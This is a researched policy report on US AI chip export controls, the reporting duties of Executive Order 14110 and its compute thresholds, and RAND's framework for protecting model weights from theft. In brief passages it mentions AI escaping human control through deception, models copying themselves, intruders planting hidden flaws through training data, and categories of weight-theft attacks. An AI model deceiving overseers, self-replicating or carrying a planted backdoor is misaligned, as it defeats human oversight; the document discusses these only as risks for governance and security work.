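BIS announced its revision on October 17, 2023, and it took effect a month later. The agency dropped the link speed altogether and rewrote the test around total processing performance (TPP) and a new measure, performance density. It defined TPP as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because chip data sheets count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The result is therefore the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the number of bits. If the chip works at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest result. It ignores the higher "sparse" speeds that manufacturers also advertise, which assume that the chip can skip some of the zeros in its calculations.

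TPP is close to the old measure of processing power. CSET suggests that BIS wanted to lower the limit from 4,800 to 1,600, so that Chinese companies couldn't just buy more of a weaker chip. A plain cut would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued data center products, which officials had no wish to control. Performance density was meant to separate modern chips from those older ones:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area

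The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and BIS measures its area in square millimeters. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count toward the total, which includes caches on the die but not separate stacks of memory. A more advanced factory can fit more processing into the same area, so a high density usually means a newer and more efficient chip.

The regulation puts data center chips into these groups:

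| TPP | Performance density | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, normally refused |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | License, normally refused |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notification |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notification |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Under 1.6 | No license under 3A090 |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Under 3.2 | No license under 3A090 |
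| Under 1,600 | Any | No license under 3A090 |

BIS kept 4,800 as a limit that applies at any density, and used 1,600 only in combination with density. CSIS is therefore only partly right to describe the revision as a reduction of the limit from 4,800 to 1,600.

Companies can't get around the limit by placing several weak chips on one circuit board, because BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips on the board. But a buyer can still connect separate boards over a network. Ten processors with a TPP of 1,599 each have a slightly higher combined TPP than an H100, though they would need far more wiring, and usually more electricity, to do the same work.

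### How Nvidia designed the H20

The new test immediately covered the A800 and H800, because Nvidia had changed only their chip-to-chip links. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the revised limits. The table uses Nvidia's published 16-bit speeds, and the density figures assume one main die per chip.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area, mm² | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
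|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | License | License |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Free | License |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | License | License |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Free | License |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | Free |

The H20's TPP is 32 points below 2,400. Above that, the chip would have needed a performance density below 1.6 to avoid the notification requirement. This would have required a die of more than 1,500 square millimeters, but lithography machines can print only about 860 square millimeters in a single exposure, so 2,400 was effectively the limit for a chip with one main die.

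A chip below the ceiling still needed a density under 3.2, so one rated at 2,368 needed a die larger than 740 square millimeters. Nvidia already had the H100's 814-square-millimeter die and could disable most of its processing power. The density rule thus gave Nvidia a reason to sell China a large, advanced die running far below its potential, because a smaller, cheaper die with the same performance would have exceeded the density limit.

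The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, so it is a much worse chip for training. But BIS no longer restricted chips by the speed of their links to other chips, and it had never restricted them by memory. Nvidia gave the H20 a 900-gigabyte-per-second link and 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which delivers about 4 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again and again. The H20 was therefore quite good at running trained models, and Nvidia could sell it without a license until April 2025, when officials began a series of reversals over its sale.

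### Notifications and Chinese companies abroad

BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing for chips in the middle groups. A seller tells BIS about the planned sale, and the government has 25 days to allow it or require a license. The seller needs a written purchase order and can't use the exception for a military buyer. If one order covers several shipments, the seller has to notify BIS only before the first.

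The exception also covers some chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP above 4,800, so sellers had to notify BIS before exporting it to China. Less powerful gaming chips could still be exported without notification. CSET noted that BIS had not said how it would decide on these notifications, which left companies unsure whether the process was a formality.

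The other large change extended the license requirement to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS had seen reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad. Some of the 43 countries, such as Russia and Iran, are under a US arms embargo, and BIS would refuse most sales to anyone there. It expected to approve most sales to the others, unless the buyer was headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

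BIS also required a license for companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in one of the embargoed countries, wherever they were buying. CSET says this was the first time the agency had used a buyer's headquarters in this way to prevent circumvention. In CSET's examples of how the two changes combine, BIS would probably refuse an H100 to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but approve one for a French cloud company's subsidiary there. It would decide case by case for a German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese company.

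The headquarters rule applied to chip purchases, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a cloud provider headquartered elsewhere, including an American one.

### Dutch and Japanese machines

In October 2022 the United States acted without its allies in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese plants could buy some Dutch and Japanese machines in place of American ones, so if the allies kept selling, the controls would take business from American companies while doing little harm to China. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea".

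The Dutch had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. In March 2023, after American lobbying, they agreed to restrict the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, from ASML's NXT:2000i onward. Japan's controls on lithography and other chipmaking equipment followed in July. That October, BIS claimed jurisdiction over some foreign-made lithography machines containing any American content, which put pressure mainly on governments that had no controls of their own.

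The allied controls came after China had bought many older machines. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it used deep ultraviolet ones with multi-patterning, which splits each fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another. This takes more steps and leaves more room for error, but TSMC had used it for its early 7-nanometer chips. The American limit at 16/14 nanometers restricted what suppliers could send to advanced plants, but not what Chinese plants could make with machines they already owned.

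BIS loosened some equipment rules during the same period. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes a companion rule of October 2023 that narrowed the products and activities covered by one of the equipment controls. The rule also gave companies from the United States and friendly countries a temporary general license, which requires no individual application.

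### The December 2024 package

BIS published its last major revision under President Biden on December 2, 2024. By then the most obvious gap in the controls was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* points out that the earlier rules restricted processors, but Chinese companies kept importing very large amounts of HBM. Huawei could design its own AI processor, the Ascend, and have SMIC make it, but it still bought the memory abroad, mostly from Samsung.

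HBM is expensive and hard to make. The industry analyst Dylan Patel estimated that it accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix had 53 percent of the market in 2023, Samsung 38 percent and Micron 9 percent, so three companies could cut off nearly the entire supply. BIS applied its controls to SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, through the foreign direct product rule, because they make their memory with American equipment.

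BIS based the limit on memory bandwidth density, the data a memory stack can deliver per second divided by its area. According to CSIS, the country-wide ban applies above 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. In practice this stopped sales of HBM2E and later generations. The older HBM2, introduced in 2016, could still go to China, but only directly to a final customer who would not use it for AI. As with processors, the ban also covered foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China.

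BIS extended its equipment controls to machines for making HBM, including some that create the tiny vertical connections between the memory's layers. It also restricted a longer list of tools for particular buyers and uses, partly to make multi-patterning harder. Many of these tools are useful for both old and new generations of chips, so BIS did not ban them for the whole country. For example, a machine that a plant can legitimately use to make 28-nanometer chips for cars can often help make 7-nanometer processors too.

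BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule to cover listed foreign-made equipment that contained even one chip made with American technology, as nearly all modern equipment does. American equipment companies had been expanding production abroad, and CSIS had reported that they did so partly to keep supplying China without breaking US law. A tool that an American company built in Malaysia and sold through a Malaysian distributor could now fall under the rules.

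This claim had two versions, one covering the most advanced tools for any buyer in China and the other a much longer list of tools for selected companies and plants. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt for exports from their own territory because they had equivalent controls, but South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia were not exempt. Officials told CSIS they hoped the exemption would persuade South Korea to adopt matching controls, though CSIS thought South Korea might prefer to let the United States impose the restriction and take the blame from China.

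The claim was broad enough to cover a Chinese machine made entirely from Chinese-built chips, since Chinese chip plants also used American equipment. US officials did not expect Chinese companies to obey it at home. In practice it was aimed at American companies and firms in allied countries, which do business in the United States and have a lot to lose from breaking its laws.

BIS added 140 names to the Entity List in the same package. Most were Chinese, and some were Japanese, South Korean or Singaporean. They included the chipmaker SwaySure and other companies that officials linked to Huawei. Two investment firms that had helped China acquire chip technology, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, were also added. BIS applied the stricter version of the new equipment rule to 16 organizations. It was responding to an old weakness of the list, that Huawei could work through unlisted companies.

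### The foundry rule of January 2025

A Chinese company could order an AI chip from a foundry such as TSMC and describe it as less powerful than it was. CSET explains that foundries had no technical means of checking a design's TPP or performance density, so they mostly had to trust the customer's description.

In October 2023 BIS gave foundries a warning sign. If a design would go into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry had to investigate further, and could do so by asking more questions, meeting the customer or examining the product. Checking for this sign was easier than working out a chip's performance from its design, but it still left much to the foundry's judgment.

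In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a further rule with more specific procedures for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips, which it said the public had asked for. The main change was that foundries now had to presume that certain advanced logic chips fell under the strictest control, unless trusted companies in the supply chain provided grounds for treating them otherwise. An unknown customer could no longer avoid that control just by giving a foundry a false description of a chip.

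### Building to the limit

Critics of the controls object that companies can design chips to fall just under any published limit. Nvidia made the A800 to get under the link limit and the H20 to get under the TPP limit. There is nothing dishonest about complying with the law this way, but engineers can redesign a chip faster than officials can revise a regulation. BIS may therefore spend years restricting products while companies keep developing the next best chip they can legally sell.

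In December 2023, Raimondo answered the objection by warning that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit so that China could still use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." In practice, BIS took more than a year after the first rule to close the A800 and H800 route, and more than two years to restrict memory. Chinese companies could build up stocks in the meantime. According to CSET, the Biden administration believed it would have to update the rules every year, which is more realistic than Raimondo's schedule but still slow compared with the chip industry.

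BIS also tried to write limits that would be harder to design around, and said performance density should "preempt future workarounds". The H20 is evidence that this partly worked, because Nvidia had to give up 85 percent of the H100's 16-bit performance in that chip, after keeping all of it in the H800.

A better defense of the controls is that they were intended to let companies sell weaker products. According to CSIS, one aim was to let American companies keep some Chinese revenue from less advanced technology. On that view, the H20's compliance with the rule does not by itself show that the controls failed. They should be judged by whether BIS measured the right thing, which it clearly had not in the case of the A800. The H20 is harder to judge because it was much weaker for training but hardly weaker for some of the work of running models. The answer depends on which of those uses officials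 most wanted to slow.

BIS could restrict a use instead of a product, so that companies had no numerical threshold to design around. It had restricted exports for use in advanced chip plants since 2022, and those were the strictest controls in the package. But they depended on suppliers knowing what a buyer would do. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had used shell companies and partners to deceive American exporters. BIS has only a few hundred staff to oversee exports, so it relies on those exporters to notice the deception.

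SMIC had an advanced plant next to an older one, and suppliers could freely serve only the older one. An automated overhead track carried silicon wafers across a bridge between the two buildings, so a machine delivered to the older plant could work on chips for the advanced one. In December 2024 BIS told exporters to treat a physical connection like this as a warning sign and to resolve it before shipping anything.

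## Government reporting of large training runs, 2023 to January 2025

BIS could learn from license applications which foreign companies wanted American chips, but American developers could buy unlimited chips and train the largest model in the world without any legal duty to tell the government. That changed on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, less than two weeks after BIS revised the chip limits. The order, which also covers subjects such as privacy, civil rights and government hiring, sets out reporting duties for frontier developers in section 4.2.

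### What developers had to report

The duties applied to developers of a "dual-use foundation model". By the definition in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text of the order, such a model has these features:

- its developer trained it on broad data;
- it generally uses self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the data itself instead of relying on labels that people wrote;
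- it has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- people can use it in a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The examples of risky tasks were helping non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities.

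Nobody can be sure before training a model how it will perform at such tasks. The order therefore covered any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential" dual-use foundation model, and used the number of operations in training as a provisional test.

A covered company had to tell the government about its current and planned training, including the physical and cybersecurity measures it used to protect the training process from "sophisticated threats". An intruder who can change the training data or code might plant a hidden flaw in a model without stealing anything. Once the model existed, the company had to report who owned and held the weights and how it protected them, but the order set no minimum standard for that protection.

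The company also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, the company had to report the results of any tests it had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier to get, found and exploited software flaws, could influence real or virtual events, or might copy itself.

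Section 4.2 only required companies to give the government information. Developers did not need permission to start a training run, and the section gave officials no power to stop one. A developer could also release a model that had done badly on the reported tests. If the results alarmed officials, they would have had to act under another law or persuade the company to hold back.

### Why the order used the Defense Production Act

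Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, and the Defense Production Act, unlike export control law, applies to companies that export nothing. The Act lets the president demand information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials can also inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony. Anyone who willfully refuses to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

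President Obama had delegated this power to the Commerce Department in 2012, which had passed it on to BIS. BIS already used the power to survey industrial sectors, usually about employment, supply chains and production. It could therefore question AI companies without first writing a new regulation. On January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

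In September 2024, BIS published a proposed rule explaining how AI fitted the act (Federal Register, 2024). Makers of aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software were already using AI models. BIS argued that the government needed to know how many American companies could build large models, whether the models were reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government normally uses the act to ask similar questions.

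A test of whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a pathogen is harder to treat as a question about industrial capacity. BIS argued that officials had to know about dangerous capabilities to judge whether the defense industry needed investment to counter them. The statute is broad and can be read that way, but safety information was plainly a large part of what the White House wanted.

The act also keeps companies' answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. Companies could be more candid as a result, but outside researchers could not check what they had told the government.

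### What 10^26 operations means in hardware

The order told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for the models and clusters it covered, and to keep them up to date. In the meantime these figures applied:

| What the duty covered | Interim threshold | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | 29,000 running for 100 days |
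| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training | 29 running for 100 days |
| Computing clusters | A peak of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with links of over 100 gigabits per second | 100,000 |

An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, close to what Meta achieved, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second:

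10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 GPU-seconds, or about 2.9 million GPU-days

Finishing the run in 100 days would take about 29,000 GPUs. Meta's cluster of 16,384 would have needed about 177 days. At $2 an hour per H100, renting the chips alone would cost roughly $140 million.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so four ordinary servers with eight GPUs each could reach it in 100 days. Training GPT-3 took about three times as many operations as this threshold. It was presumably set low for fear that a model working directly on genetic or protein sequences could help someone design a pathogen while being much smaller than a chatbot. A university laboratory or a start-up could afford to train such a model.

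The interim test covered "any model" above these counts, whether or not it met the order's own definition of a dual-use foundation model. A biological model with only a few billion parameters, trained only on protein sequences, would not meet that definition but would still have to be reported if it exceeded the count.

Owners of large clusters had to report the clusters' existence, location and computing power. The cluster threshold was high compared with the model threshold of 10^26 operations. A company could reach 10^26 operations in 100 days with less than a third of the hardware in a reportable cluster, while a cluster at the threshold could do so in 29 days. The order also didn't specify the bit length of the operations to be counted. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so counting 8-bit operations would halve the number of H100s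 needed to reach the cluster threshold, from 100,000 to 50,000. BIS had avoided this problem in its chip controls by multiplying speed by bit length.

In September 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and said the model threshold was above all or virtually all models in use. Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was below it. If the largest runs kept doubling in size every six months, a successor would exceed the threshold about eight months later, in the spring of 2025.

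The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations, which Llama 3.1 exceeds. Exceeding it has heavier consequences than in the United States. Ansari lists duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents.

### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

Foreign developers could also train models in rented American data centers. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed on January 29, 2024, collecting information about these runs from the cloud companies. The proposal relied on the president's emergency economic powers, rather than the Defense Production Act, and on an order President Trump had signed on January 19, 2021. That order was about hackers who rented American servers under false names and moved to new ones before investigators caught up.

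BIS combined that older plan with the new concern about AI. American cloud providers would have to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including those who wanted only a small web server. They would collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and the same details for anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or had substantial control over it. BIS left out national identification numbers as too burdensome. Each provider could design its own checks to suit its risks, but would need a plan for customers whose identity it could not establish, such as refusing them an account.

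Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to make similar checks. But BIS did not count an American cloud company's foreign subsidiary as an American provider, so customers who rented from a subsidiary's own data centers abroad might have avoided the checks.

The provider would also have to report any transaction that it knew could let a foreign person train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. BIS defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a provider couldn't avoid reporting by deliberately staying ignorant. The report would have to identify the customer and state that a covered training run existed. BIS could have used these reports to see how much Chinese companies were relying on rented American chips, a practice that the chip controls of the time largely did not restrict.

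The order's interim test for these reports could miss large training runs on smaller clusters. A run had to both exceed 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer who trained a model for 100 days on a cluster of 29,000 H100s would meet the first condition but not the second. BIS planned to write its own conditions and suggested that they might depend on the computing power used in pre-training.

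Cloud companies already have much of the information they would need to report large training runs. Ansari points out that their billing systems record the type of chip, the hours of use and the network traffic. In one line of research, software identified AI training from power draw and network use with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But those tests were in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a training run among several providers so that none of them sees the whole run.

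This proposal gave the commerce secretary one power to restrict access. If the secretary found that a foreign person had a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or that a foreign jurisdiction had many such users, the secretary could limit or prohibit their accounts. The size of a training run was not a ground for restriction, so a foreign developer with no link to cyberattacks could have trained a model of any size as long as the provider reported it.

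*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but argued that the proposed methods would be ineffective. When the department asked for early views on identity checks in 2021, some companies and groups had similarly expected capable hackers to get past the checks and honest foreign customers to move to foreign clouds. The objection is stronger against identity checks on small accounts than against reports on training runs, because a hacker can switch servers in minutes, while a large training run needs tens of thousands of connected GPUs, which few places have.

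### The plan for quarterly reports

The January 2024 survey was a one-time request. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed quarterly reporting. American companies, and anyone else in the United States, would have to email BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months, and about any large cluster acquired or planned.

BIS would then send detailed questions on the subjects in the order. The company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any request for clarification. After a company stopped doing anything reportable, it would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each of 15 reporting companies, which would cost little compared with a $140 million training run.

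A company that decided in late April to start a 100-day training run on May 1 would have missed the April 15 deadline, so it would first report the run on July 15, when three-quarters of the training was done. It would then have 30 days to answer BIS's questions, so it could send the details after the run had finished on August 9. Such a schedule can keep officials up to date on an industry, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a particular run should go ahead. Most large runs take longer to plan, so officials would usually have had earlier notice.

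BIS also proposed changing the definition of a large cluster by raising the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data center. It left biological models for a separate survey.

A company would still have supplied the operation count itself. Ansari objects that neither the United States nor the European Union has an independent technical way to check such figures or detect unreported runs. BIS could have inspected records under the Defense Production Act, but its inspectors would have needed to know what to look for.

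Ansari also credits the order with showing that reporting by developers and cloud companies is workable. BIS did at least complete one survey of developers, but reporting by cloud companies was only proposed, so the order provides no evidence of how well it would have worked.

### The revocation of January 20, 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th among 78 actions, all from Biden's presidency. The reasons given for the list as a whole were diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", with no mention of AI.

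Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, claiming that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. On January 23, 2025, Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Its fact sheet described Biden's requirements as unnecessarily burdensome for companies. Trump had already revoked Biden's order on January 20, although Ansari attributes the revocation to the January 23 order.

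Neither reason fits section 4.2 very well. The reports covered computing power, security and dangerous capabilities, not a model's politics, and the requirement applied to at most 15 very rich companies. The administration might have worried more that officials who received test results might later want power to act on them.

According to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, the January 23 order also told senior advisers to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, including any regulations. The advisers had to identify anything that conflicted with the new policy. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* noted at the time that the full effect was still unclear.

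BIS had not finalized either of its proposals by then. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and rules, still lists the quarterly reports as a proposal, based on a copy from November 2024. The revocation removed BIS's instruction to collect the reports. BIS kept its survey powers under the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could send AI companies another questionnaire without asking Congress.

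The identity checks on cloud customers kept more of their legal basis. Trump's 2021 order was not among the 78 revoked actions, and in March 2025 the White House told Congress that the national emergency over cyberattacks remained in effect. But the requirement to report foreign training runs came from Biden's order, which had been revoked. BIS appears not to have published a formal withdrawal of either proposal.

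### The dispute over counting operations

Debate over the 10^26-operation threshold continued after the order ended, partly because BIS had reused the number in its January 2025 export control on model weights. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that the number of operations is an imperfect measure of risk and say regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what a developer must do. They would have regulators use it to identify the few models worth a closer look, then test those models.

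Their case depends heavily on timing, because a developer can estimate the count before training starts, when there is no model to test. The estimate is easy to make and hard to dispute, and outsiders can in principle check it against the hardware. Using the count also spares small developers, whose models are less likely to have the most dangerous general abilities.

Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, is much more skeptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often outperform older ones many times their size because developers have found better data and training methods. Developers can also improve a finished model with little extra training, for instance by giving it tools. She thinks a fixed threshold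 is likely to fail, and that supporters of thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. If governments do use thresholds, she recommends adjusting them over time and combining them with other measures of risk.

Hooker also noted that hardly any existing models met the threshold in Biden's order. Officials had therefore aimed it at risks they expected from future models rather than at harm from current ones. The choice of 10^26 rested on a forecast, though supporters would say that is the point of an early warning.

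How much Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds matters depends on what happens when a model crosses one. Under section 4.2, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only had to file some paperwork. A dangerous model below it was the more serious error, since officials would have heard nothing about it. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, objected to compute thresholds even for reporting, but Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument where a report is the only consequence. Hooker's criticism is much stronger when the same threshold determines whether a company may export something.

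Gupta and Reddie go further than Hooker and see the order as another case of regulating what is easy to measure instead of the harm itself. The White House justified the order by what AI might do, such as helping people make weapons, but made the duties depend on the amount of computing power used in training. They argue that this gives companies a reason to design models that stay below the threshold, and that the models above it are then not necessarily the dangerous ones. The rule is also hard to defend when a new administration wants to change it, because nobody has specified what it was meant to prevent.

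Trump's revocation fits that last point. His administration could dismiss the reports as a burden without arguing that biological weapons or automated hacking were less dangerous than Biden had thought. But a more precise definition of harm would not necessarily have prevented the revocation, since Republicans had campaigned against the order.

Section 4.2's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes the ability to perform dangerous tasks. The compute threshold determined which companies had to report, but they had to report much more than compute, including test results on several of those tasks. Gupta and Reddie's criticism that officials replaced harm with a number is therefore only partly fair to section 4.2. They are right about the provisional rule, under which any model above the threshold qualified, whatever it could do.

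They also argue that large companies can afford to report while small laboratories often can't, which gives the large companies more influence over what regulators see. This argument is weak at the threshold of 10^26 operations, because any developer that can pay for a training run that large can also pay to report it. It is stronger at the biological threshold, which a small laboratory could reach with four servers.

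Their alternative is to define the weaponization of AI by someone's intentional use of a system to do harm or by what the system can immediately do, and to measure it with continually updated tests. Officials would look at a system's data and algorithms as well as its computing power. This approach is better aimed at the actual danger but harder to carry out, because someone has to build reliable tests for dangerous abilities, keep them current, and decide which of a very large number of systems to test. Heim and Koessler's filter was meant to help with that choice.

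### Reasoning models

On September 12, 2024, the day after BIS published its quarterly reporting proposal, OpenAI released a preview of o1, an early reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before answering, so they use more computing power for each question. Developers also train them with a further round of reinforcement learning, in which software rewards attempts that reach a correct answer. Both uses of computing power come after pre-training, which had previously accounted for most of the operations.

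Whether training done after pre-training counted toward the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations depended on which document applied. Biden's order covered a *model* trained with more than 10^26 operations, which suggests adding up all the stages. BIS's quarterly reporting proposal covered a training *run* above the threshold. It defined training to include reinforcement learning, but did not specify whether separate stages formed one run. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but neither stage exceeds it alone. If BIS had counted only pre-training, as its cloud proposal suggested it might, the developer could have expanded reinforcement learning indefinitely without reporting anything.

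Better drafting could solve that problem without undermining Heim and Koessler's argument. The computing power used to answer questions poses a harder problem for it. A company can get better results from the same weights by letting the model work longer, which adds nothing to the training count. Two models with identical training totals may therefore differ greatly in what they can do for a user with a large budget. The order's cluster reports would have helped a little, since owners had to report large clusters even if they used them mostly to serve customers.

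Reasoning models support Hooker's claim that a fixed threshold for training operations misses important sources of ability. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released on the day Trump revoked the order, was competitive with o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. Its base model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek's technical report, so the usual formula comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. Computing power still matters for reasoning models, because their developers and users get better results by using more of it.

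Gupta and Reddie also cite R1, as evidence that companies can train very good models on chips the export controls allowed. They propose testing what a model can do, which would catch a model like R1 where a training threshold would not. But a reasoning model's score depends on how long testers let it work. A model that fails to find a software flaw with a dollar's worth of computing power might find it with a thousand dollars' worth. Testers would therefore have to choose a budget, and officials would again be setting a limit in units of computing power.

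## Protecting model weights and training sites from theft

Anyone who copies a finished model can use it without obtaining the chips to train it or reporting a training run to officials. In 2024 and 2025 the Biden administration therefore came to treat security at American AI laboratories as a complement to its chip policy. Its October 2023 order had only required developers to report how they protected their weights.

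### What a thief would gain

The most detailed study of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for the research organization RAND (2024). They focused on weights because a thief who steals them gets the result of all the chips, data and research that went into a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for about 15.6 trillion tokens of output, roughly as much text as Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1.

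A thief would still need some hardware, and would have to know the model's architecture or work it out from the weights. The hardware is the smaller obstacle. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs and running it takes only a few. Export controls might keep a Chinese company from getting enough GPUs to train such a model, but would hardly keep it from getting the few needed to run a stolen one.

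Chip controls would still be useful after a theft of model weights. The thief gets one model, which will soon be out of date, and needs large numbers of chips to train a successor or serve millions of customers. The exception would be a stolen model good enough at AI research to help the thief catch up. A thief could also run the model without the developer's safeguards and monitoring, which is a reason to protect weights even from people with no connection to China.

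### How RAND ranked attackers and defenses

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. With their help, it divided attackers into five classes by resources and skill, from amateurs to the best-equipped states. It then listed 38 ways to obtain model weights, in nine categories. The methods include software break-ins, stolen credentials, compromised suppliers, physical entry and the recruitment of insiders. Most had been used in real attacks on other targets.

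The experts scored each of the 38 attack methods from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic defenses. A low score can still mean a serious risk if the attacker keeps trying. If one operation has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 65 percent.

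The team defined five security levels to match the five classes of attacker. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers attacking at random | Standard commercial security products, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Good practice applied everywhere, weights kept only on servers, outside reviews |
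| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Tight limits on access, software that resists copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state agencies | Critical protections built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

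SL4 covers "routine" operations, meaning those that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 covers the handful to which such a state gives its highest priority. The definition of SL5 is also more tentative. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

RAND concluded in May 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. Attackers had already breached US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had spent heavily on security. Frontier developers face an added difficulty because their customers expect online access to the model at any hour.

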